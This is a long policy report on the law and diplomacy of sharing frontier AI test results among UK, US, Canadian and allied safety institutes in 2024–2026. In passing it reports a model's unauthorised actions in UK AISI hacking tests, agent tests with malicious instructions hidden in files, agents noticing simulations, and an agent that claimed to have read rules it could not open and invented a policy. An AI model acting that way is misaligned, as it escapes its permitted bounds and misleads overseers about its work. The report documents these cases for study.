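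Section 243 of the Enterprise Act 2002 allows the Competition and Markets Authority and some other British public bodies to give certain company information to overseas authorities for listed purposes. A similar provision for UK AISI would make it clearer whether the institute could share information when a developer refuses consent, but it would also give developers a reason to hand over less.

### Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act

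Article 78(5) of the European Union's AI Act allows, but does not require, the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, including AI companies' secrets, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) where necessary. They must first have an arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

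UK AISI and CAISI probably don't qualify as regulators in the ordinary sense, because neither can make rules for developers or penalise them. One could argue for a broader reading, since the institutes do much the same technical work as the Commission's AI Office and a confidentiality arrangement could bind them as firmly as it would bind a regulator. But the article is an exception to a duty of secrecy, and the law may have required companies to supply the information, so a developer that objected would have a decent case for reading the exception narrowly.

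The Commission could avoid the question by asking the developer to consent. It could also deal with a foreign regulator instead of the institute, but that regulator might have no staff able to use a technical finding.

### A worked example with three governments

In a hypothetical case, CAISI tests an American company's unreleased model on a private set of dangerous biology tasks, and the model succeeds at 60% of them. CAISI wants to share this result with UK AISI, which has not tested the model, and UK AISI then wants to pass it to Canada's institute. The developer's agreement with CAISI does not mention foreign governments. At first, the finding is unclassified and includes the model's name.

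#### From CAISI to UK AISI

CAISI should ask the developer for written consent to share the name, the score and a short description of the tasks. With that consent, the Trade Secrets Act is very unlikely to be an obstacle. CAISI doesn't need the British government's permission to send a warning, but the two institutes should first agree on how UK AISI will protect it.

If the developer refuses or takes too long to answer, CAISI's legal position depends on what it sends. CAISI can share its own task set. It can't lawfully send the developer's safeguard design, because the Trade Secrets Act almost certainly covers it and no law appears to authorise the transfer. The law is less clear on the named score. CAISI could argue that the score is its own work and reveals nothing about how the model operates. The developer could reply that CAISI got the score by examining a secret product, and that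 it reveals what the product can do. The developer has the better argument before the model's release, especially if the model's existence is still secret.

The score should not need an export licence. The tasks and any transcripts might contain controlled details about pathogens, so CAISI would have to check them more carefully, even if a British researcher read them in Maryland.

A journalist could then request CAISI's message to UK AISI. The fourth exemption would probably protect the model's name and any details from the developer, but it is less certain to protect the score. The fifth exemption, which covers many discussions within and between US agencies, might not help, because the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) that it didn't cover requests to foreign governments. CAISI could therefore find it easier to withhold its internal draft than the email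 it sent to UK AISI. If the agreement were a CRADA, CAISI could exempt the score from disclosure for up to five years.

A request to UK AISI for the same email would probably fail while the model remained secret. Section 27 would protect the email as confidential information from the United States, and section 41 would protect anything in it that came from the developer. Officials might also rely on section 24, because the tasks concern biological weapons.

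#### From UK AISI to Canada's institute

To be safe, UK AISI needs two permissions before passing Canada a finding that CAISI sent it in confidence: one from CAISI and one from the developer, because the information is still the developer's secret. Consent to share the finding with the UK doesn't cover Canada unless both the developer and CAISI said so.

The Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply to British officials, but the British duty of confidence does, and the developer could try to use it against UK AISI. UK AISI might answer that a narrow warning served the public interest, as the psychiatrist's report did in *Egdell*. That argument would be strong if release were days away and Canada could use the warning to protect people, but weak if UK AISI had time to ask permission and didn't.

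UK AISI would seek CAISI's permission more to keep its trust than to comply with the law. The Official Secrets Act is unlikely to prevent a transfer that a minister has approved, but if UK AISI ignored CAISI's wishes, CAISI might not share later warnings. If the material includes American technology under export control, US rules still apply when it moves from Britain to Canada, so UK AISI would have to check those as well.

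An information request would face a stricter rule in Canada than in the other two countries. Under section 13 of Canada's Access to Information Act, an institution must refuse to release information it obtained in confidence from a foreign government, unless that government agrees or has made the information public. This rule should reassure both CAISI and UK AISI, but only if UK AISI makes clear that it is sending the finding in confidence.

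If UK AISI had tested the model itself under its own agreement, it would need only the developer's permission, not CAISI's, to share what it found.

#### If the finding is classified

If the information is classified, American officials must approve its transfer to Britain, and Britain would normally need their approval again before sharing it with Canada. The developer's consent can't replace either approval. Classification doesn't remove the developer's rights, so CAISI may still need the developer's consent as well.

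The message would travel through secure channels, and UK AISI staff without clearance could not read it. The institute might learn only that another part of the British government had received something about an AI model. The researchers best able to understand the result might see it only after others in government had.

Freedom of information requests would be very unlikely to succeed. Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act protects properly classified information, and British officials could rely on sections 24 and 27 of the UK Freedom of Information Act, which cover national security and international relations. Anyone who leaked the information would also face greater legal risk, because it would be easier to show that the disclosure was damaging.

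The developer could still give UK AISI its own access to the model if export rules allowed it. UK AISI might then reach a similar score without seeing the classified finding. It could share that result with Canada if the developer agreed and British officials didn't classify it.

#### If the finding doesn't name the model

CAISI could instead report that "an unreleased model" succeeded at 60% of the tasks. The Trade Secrets Act protects information about a particular person or company, so it is much less likely to cover a finding that can't be traced to one. The duty of confidence is also much less likely to apply. If nobody can identify the developer, CAISI and UK AISI can probably share the result without the developer's consent.

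Removing the developer's name may not conceal its identity. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the recipients may know which one is about to release a model. The date of the test or an unusual detail about the model's behaviour could also identify the developer. CAISI could reduce the risk by reporting a range instead of an exact score, or by combining results from several companies' models.

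Removing the developer's name from a finding also makes it easier for the public to obtain, because it weakens the arguments about commercial secrecy. To withhold the finding, officials would have to rely more on the danger of revealing the test tasks. If the finding is classified, removing the name changes little, since an authorised official still has to declassify it or approve its release.

Withholding the developer's name also limits what recipients can do. UK AISI could warn British health officials that a dangerous capability existed, but it could not ask the right developer for access or find out when the model would be released. Canada's institute might hear about the same 60% result from both CAISI and UK AISI and conclude that two models had reached it. A shared reference number would prevent that mistake without identifying the company.

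#### What officials may do but might not

Even without a developer's consent to share its confidential information, CAISI could probably suggest that UK AISI seek early access to the next models from all the leading developers. The suggestion would reveal little about any one company, and UK AISI might guess why CAISI had made it. Cautious lawyers might still object, because the suggestion is useful only if it conveys something secret.

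Under the Trade Secrets Act, a CAISI employee who shares more than the law allows can lose their job or go to prison, but the Act has no penalty for failing to warn an ally. Unless managers have agreed in advance on what staff may send, an employee who is unsure about the law has good reason to wait for the developer's answer, even if the model comes out first.

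## The US hold on British access in 2026

From June 2026 the US government took a growing part in deciding who outside the American companies could use their strongest models early. In September UK AISI did not get early access because the White House had asked the companies not to give it their new models. This hold was on parallel access and had nothing to do with what CAISI was willing to pass on.

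### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities passed a threshold that officials would set through classified tests. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

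The order names no foreign government and doesn't define "trusted partners". Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests banks and power companies more than a foreign testing laboratory. UK AISI might still count as a trusted partner, in which case the US government would get the model first. Or it might be a kind of outside tester that the order doesn't cover. The order doesn't forbid a developer from giving both governments access on the same day.

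A 30-day head start for the US government could use up all the time UK AISI normally gets, since outside testers probably had less than 30 days with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with GPT-5. A developer that gave the US government the full 30 days might have to postpone its launch to give the British a similar period. A draft from May allowed a longer head start of up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

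The order also rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer could decline to take part without violating it.

The US government's access would come with conditions on confidentiality, non-disclosure and use of the model, and with protections against theft by insiders. These conditions protect the developer but could stop American officials from telling UK AISI what they found. The tests of hacking ability are classified, and the order provides for sharing the assessments only with AI developers and researchers.

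CAISI has little formal power under the order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. The National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, is also consulted. Other officials had more say than CAISI over early access, so UK AISI's working relationship with CAISI was of limited use in securing it.

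### The June export order

A week after the order, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company would distribute Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government" through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving such organisations restricted models. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Glasswing had recently grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

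Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans.

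The exact legal basis is unclear. Anthropic described an export control directive that cited "national security authorities", without identifying a particular law or regulation. The Commerce Department can notify a single company that certain exports need a licence. A letter with immediate effect would fit that power, but the government may have used a different one.

The letter gave no details of the security concern either. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass something in the model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Commerce Department had raised concerns that people could get round the models' safeguards. If so, the order shut out foreign testers who could have helped, including UK AISI, which has a long record of finding such flaws and could have checked how serious this one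 was. As written, the ban covered the institute's British staff, though it isn't known whether they already had access to either model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended.

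UK AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the unauthorised actions in its tests began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's hacking safeguards were off. So less than a month after the export ban ended, the British government had a version that very few people outside the United States could use.

### Who chose the early users

Citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported in mid-July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reprinted by ChinaTechNews). Previously, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI those of Daybreak, its similar programme. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model.

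A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because choosing who gets a model early is different from deciding whether a company may release it, and the June order lets the government help choose trusted partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presented the news as a shift of power from the companies to the government, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large claim.

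The only approval on record is the one Anthropic dated to 26 June. The export controls were still in force then, so Anthropic needed permission to give foreign nationals access, and the approval doesn't prove that the government had the same control in July. But the approval does make CNBC's report easier to believe. Anthropic had just lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks because of one letter, so it had good reason to treat an official's view of its partner list as more than advice.

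That same week, the White House launched a clearinghouse for government and industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs. The June order that called for it described its members as AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order didn't mention allied governments, although Britain runs much of the same software and would want the repairs just as quickly.

### Mythos 5.1

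Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI first. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. According to Jones, users had to join one of two schemes, one for security professionals and one for life scientists. Anthropic had developed the life sciences scheme with the government.

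Despite the hold, UK AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was on general sale from the first day. UK AISI missed the chance to test before release and didn't get Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards.

The looser version matters most for the subjects UK AISI cares about. Fable 5.1's filters block many requests about hacking and biology, including some harmless ones, so testers would often learn about the filters rather than the model. Fable 5.1 does let anyone search source code for flaws, so UK AISI could have measured that skill without special access. Without that access, it would have been harder to measure whether the model could turn the flaws into a working attack.

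Anthropic's findings gave outsiders reason to examine the models more closely. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with the models, rated their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this judgment, which UK AISI could check with its private biology tests. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe caused by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in hacking tests, presumably including the one at UK AISI.

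OpenAI made a different choice at almost the same time. Jones reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI had rated that model's hacking ability as "critical", so a model's danger alone can't explain why the institute got access to one model and not the other.

### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Politico's report, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico also reported, citing Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

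It isn't clear when the office made the request. A request before September would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI's decision to share Astra would then need another explanation, perhaps that American officials had already finished with that model. If the request came later, Anthropic must have withheld Mythos 5.1 for another reason, such as the limits it had already agreed with the government. Early reports described the Mythos 5.1 decision as Anthropic's own, but under Politico's account the White House was at least partly responsible.

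It's also uncertain which models the request covered. Kelly linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If Kelly is right, UK AISI missed three more models. But this was IT Pro's interpretation of Politico's report, and neither company had confirmed it when the article came out.

The request had no stated legal force, consistent with the administration's general approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House unveiled an accord with the AI industry on 29 September and that the Vice President praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them. An informal request is quicker than a regulation and easier to withdraw. It is also harder for outsiders to check, since the government need not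 publish it or give reasons.

### The reversal in October

The hold ended, at least officially, less than three weeks after Politico revealed it. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again allowing American developers to give UK AISI models before release. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this.

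Some of these events have much better sourcing than others.

| Event | Confirmed by name | Reported from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release | Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access | – |
| The White House asked the companies to wait | – | A senior US official and another person told Politico; a British official told Bloomberg |
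| The aim was to secure American systems first | – | The senior US official told Politico |
| The White House dropped the request | Narayan confirmed that British access would continue | – |

No American official commented by name on the request or its withdrawal in any of these reports. In September, the White House didn't reply to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. None of the three immediately responded to Reuters for its story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), published in Deccan Chronicle. In October, representatives of Trump and the two companies again did not immediately comment to Reuters, The Straits Times reported.

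It is still very likely that the request happened, because a British official and an American official described it to different news organisations, and their governments had opposite interests in the matter. The stated reason for the request is less certain, because it comes from one American official who was defending the policy.

The cause of the reversal is harder to establish because the American side hasn't explained its decision. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international safety work, and noted that two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. All of these may have helped.

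### Securing American systems first

The senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because defenders need time to repair the software flaws that a model finds, and every extra organisation with access adds some risk that the model, or a flaw it has found, will leak before the repairs are done. UK AISI's trouble in July may have made American officials more nervous, though the official didn't mention it.

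But giving UK AISI access to a model is a much smaller step than releasing it to a wide group of partners. The institute can usually test a model without holding a copy. Its results could also help the US fix flaws faster, because the two countries use much of the same software and the British team is very experienced in this kind of testing. Excluding the institute for a month reduces the risk of a leak only slightly, and it deprives the US of a second opinion when it is most useful.

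The security argument is weakest for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic withheld it from UK AISI, the company had already cleared private American organisations to use it, and anyone could buy Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards. The US government could reasonably worry about Mythos 5.1 in particular because its safeguards were weaker. But if private American organisations could hold it safely, it's hard to see why an allied government's laboratory could not, especially one that had used Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards off only weeks before.

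The official also gave a simpler reason for the request: "Because they're American companies". That is a claim to the right to go first, and it doesn't depend on how much risk UK AISI adds. Many governments would probably claim the same right over companies on their own territory. The September request matched the first half of the Bletchley plan, in which the home government tests a model and then informs its allies. There is no public sign that the White House offered to send Britain its results in the meantime, which would have made the delay much less harmful.

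### Whether it was settled policy

The same official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's record makes this doubtful if the official meant a long-standing policy, since any earlier rule that Washington must go first had no visible effect. The institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before US AISI had announced an agreement with any developer, and it worked on unreleased models and safeguards with both companies in 2025.

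The claim is more plausible for the period since June 2026, when the executive order set out a sequence in which the government sees a model before other partners. UK AISI's known tests of Mythos 5 took place in late July, more than six weeks after Anthropic launched the model and a month after the US government approved its return to some American organisations. A policy of giving Americans access before foreign partners would therefore have allowed them. However, the tests do rule out a general US objection to letting the British institute use a restricted model.

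GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the claim, because UK AISI examined it in the week it came out. OpenAI was following the policy if American officials had finished their own review by then; otherwise, the policy did not cover "every" frontier model. Nobody has published the dates that would show which is true.

The order also doesn't require the delay that the White House asked for in September. Under the order, a developer may offer the government a model up to 30 days before other partners get it. According to Politico, the White House asked the companies to hold models back until the US government had tested them. The published accounts give no time limit. If there was none, UK AISI could not have planned around the delay, and a slow American review could have kept it waiting past the launch.

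Most likely, officials had developed a practice over the summer and the official described it as a policy. The White House dropped it soon after it became public, which suggests it was not very settled.

### The British reply

The British government avoided criticising anyone in public. When news of the Mythos 5.1 decision broke, the Cabinet Office told reporters that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The statement didn't make clear whether the institute had received the model, but De Zoete acknowledged that it had not.

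There was more concern in private. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier AI, and growing unease that the administration had disclosed so little about its framework for testing models. IT Pro described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. That label fits the developers less well after Politico's report, since the White House had asked them to hold back and OpenAI had continued to share at least one major model.

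Britain had few ways to object, since it can't legally demand a model. It could have threatened to restrict the sale of untested models in Britain, but that would have hurt British users and annoyed the US government, which it was trying to persuade. Britain chose quiet diplomacy, which worked quickly, but there was no public explanation of what the two sides had agreed.

In London on 12 October, Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be careful, because the White House had withdrawn an informal request and could easily make another.

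On the same day, he announced a task force to protect British government systems from attacks that use AI. Two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. UK AISI needs access to a model to test what it can do, while the people who run British networks need to use the model every day to find and repair flaws. The reported reversal covers testing, but doesn't allow British hospitals or government departments to use Mythos.

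### Access since October

According to Reuters, the October announcement means developers "can" give the British government early access without displeasing the administration, so sharing is voluntary. It's unclear whether the US government still gets access first. If it does, UK AISI could get a model only a day before launch, which ministers could still truthfully call "pre-release" access. It's also unclear whether British testers will receive versions with reduced safeguards, as they did with Mythos 5.

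No written terms between the two governments are publicly known. They may exist, since governments often keep such arrangements private, or the understanding may rest on conversations between officials. In that case, a change of staff in Washington or London could reopen the question.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4. The best evidence about the reversal would be whether UK AISI tested these models before release, but that is not established. Gemini 4 would be a weaker test than the other two because the reports of the September request mention only OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the official's reasoning would also apply to Google, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

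American access has continued to widen. On 30 November, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's cloud service for American government customers (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). American public bodies can therefore use Mythos to repair their own systems, whatever British testers have been allowed to see, but the offer is not evidence that Anthropic kept the model from UK AISI.

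## What the international network of institutes shares

The British and American institutes also belong to an international network with eight other members. Since 2024 its members have run the same tests, compared methods and written guidance together. Members don't have to share developers' secrets with each other, and no public document shows that any member has done so through the network.

### The founding documents

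At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced that they aimed to create the network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that the signatories "may" take. These include "the sharing of information about models", such as their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate". The signatories may also exchange tests and datasets, and promote "appropriate research security practices". That last phrase is the closest thing to a secrecy rule in either founding document, and it sets no standard for institutes to meet.

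The statement praises institutes for their work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". It doesn't mention unreleased models, so a developer who read it in 2024 would have had little reason to expect governments to share confidential information about them.

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but did not join separately, while Kenya joined without having signed. TIME called China's absence notable at a time of growing tension between China and the United States over AI.

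The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on four areas of work in their *Mission Statement* (2024): research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. In testing, they "plan to work towards" common best practices. This work "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". These results could include UK AISI's findings on an unreleased Claude model. But the member that holds the results decides whether sharing them is appropriate, and it could choose never to do so.

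The mission statement does not mention developers' consent, how recipients should protect the information they receive, or whether they may pass it on. Unlike the US-UK memorandum of April 2024, it does not make sharing subject to national laws and contracts. Those laws and contracts still bind members, but the Network gives developers no extra protection. If UK AISI sent a finding to all nine other members, the finding's secrecy would depend on each recipient's own promises and laws.

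The network's aim of including other countries also fits poorly with secrecy. Members plan to share information and technical tools in an accessible way with countries "at all levels of development". That works well for free software and public tests, but not for details of how a safeguard is designed.

### Changes of name and leadership

The United States was the Network's first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. It did not remain chair for long after the change of administration in Washington. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, recorded that the chair was still undecided between the Paris summit of February 2025 and July.

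In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the change in a wider trend, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name fits fairly well, because most of the Network's work has been about how to measure what models do.

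The United States stayed in the Network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence", and it plans to keep advocating for US interests there. NIST's list of aims doesn't include sharing findings with allies, though it doesn't rule that out.

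### The joint tests

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The full Network does not appear to have published another since then, but Singapore and South Korea ran their own follow-up.

| Published | Who ran the tests | Models | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes |
| February 2025 | Mainly Singapore and the UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Yes |
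| July 2025 | Mainly Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia | Six main models, all unnamed | Four of the six |
| January 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Four models, all unnamed | Two of the four |

#### November 2024: three scores for one model

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The tests were probably too easy to tell the best models apart, but the institutes wanted to learn how to test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

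The scores differed a lot for a single model.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before correction (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

To find out why the mathematics scores differed, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on how much the model could write and to the way their software extracted the final answer from its text. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six percentage points and nearly matched the American one.

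The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. This difference in effort alone could account for a gap of more than nine points, even though no institute had made an error. A government that compared a British score for one unreleased model with an American score for another could easily mistake such a gap for a real difference in ability.

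The institutes could resolve the mathematics disagreement quickly because Llama was public. They would normally need the developer's consent to exchange logs of an unreleased model, and it isn't known whether the British and American institutes exchanged logs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1.

In the language tests, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American institute had given the model worked examples only in English, and members suggested that native speakers could help make later tests fairer.

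#### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise took up that suggestion. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the Network presented the results at the Paris summit. Members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around safeguards into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They then tested two open-weight models on the English and translated questions. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B.

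Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had another AI model grade the answers. Speakers of each language then checked the grades. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with some of them, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). An institute without speakers of those languages could have missed these errors. Access to such speakers is an advantage of a large network, and members can provide it without having a leading AI company at home.

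The UK also led a test of Mistral Large's hacking abilities. The test used Cybench, the public set of challenges that US AISI had used on Sonnet and o1, and an internal set of about 13,000 prompts that France had developed. Members then used UK AISI's Inspect software to read records of the model's attempts. The sharing of France's prompts is the clearest known case of non-public material being shared through the Network. France owned the prompts, so it could share them without a developer's permission.

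The United States had a smaller part in this exercise. The Paris summary credits it with input on the hacking tests, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) doesn't list it among the nine members that took part in the language tests.

#### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise tested models working as agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participating members, not including the United States. However, the hacking tests used a version of Cybench published by the US institute, CAISI. US representatives also attended the Vancouver meeting where members discussed the results, according to the Australian Government (2025).

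Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This half tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, some included a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file, and others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

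The larger of the two agents passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. These figures don't measure only safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using its tools wrongly. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless.

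The UK led the other half, which covered hacking. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and an easier public test, changing one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could use on a task produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the practice computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

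Members chose not to name any of the models, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. According to UK AISI's summary, more random output made Model F less accurate and barely affected Model E. Seah and colleagues report the opposite in the full report, and their statistical analysis and detailed results both support that version, so the summary probably swapped the labels. Outsiders can't rerun the test to confirm this because they don't know which models were used.

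#### January 2026: Singapore and South Korea

Six months later, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published a follow-up on whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models. The institutes used realistic email addresses and copies of real software because agents in the earlier exercise had sometimes detected that they were in a simulation.

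The table gives some of the results from Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, South Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

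Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their figures for Model A would lead to very different decisions. A hospital might consider using an agent under close supervision if it did its work safely and correctly 39% of the time, but probably not if it did so only 8% of the time. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the test set-up and the software around the agents. For example, South Korea's set-up stopped 41 of Model C's 110 runs for taking too many steps, while Singapore's stopped 13.

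Some failures were clear regardless of the set-up. One agent could not open the company's data-sharing rules but stated that it had read them, then invented a policy and followed it.

### Why the choice of models matters

The first two exercises used only open-weight models, which made cooperation much easier because each institute could download its own copy instead of sharing a login. The developers could not withdraw the models, and the test logs contained only what other users could find out for themselves. Members could therefore exchange everything they produced and publish as much as they liked, subject only to the models' licences.

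The later exercises also used closed models. The reports don't state whether these were on general release, but they very probably were. Singapore and South Korea both ran the large closed agent from the July exercise, and South Korea tried it at eleven levels of randomness. If the model had been unreleased, the developer would have had to give at least two governments access and let several others read the transcripts, and the reports mention no such arrangement.

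A public closed model avoids most of the same problems, since each institute can use it as an ordinary customer. It is less convenient for comparing results, because the company can change the model or its filters at any time, and two institutes might then test slightly different systems without knowing it.

Because these exercises use public models, they can't provide warning about a model before its release. That wasn't their purpose, since members were studying the tests more than the models. A poor score for Gemma 2 in Telugu is useful to people who build tests for Telugu speakers, but a government can't use it to learn what Anthropic or OpenAI will release next month.

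The exercises can still make confidential findings easier to use. Suppose CAISI tells Canada's institute that an unreleased model solved 30% of a set of hacking challenges. After the Network's exercises, the Canadian institute would know to ask how many attempts the model had, how much text it could generate and how hard CAISI had tried to improve its score. The answers mostly describe CAISI's own methods, so CAISI could usually give them without revealing more of the developer's secrets.

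### What the whole Network shares

Members share test questions, translations, software, grading instructions, and records from model tests. The tested models were probably all public. Members have also agreed on a research agenda for the risks of AI-generated images and other synthetic content. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for this research at the launch.

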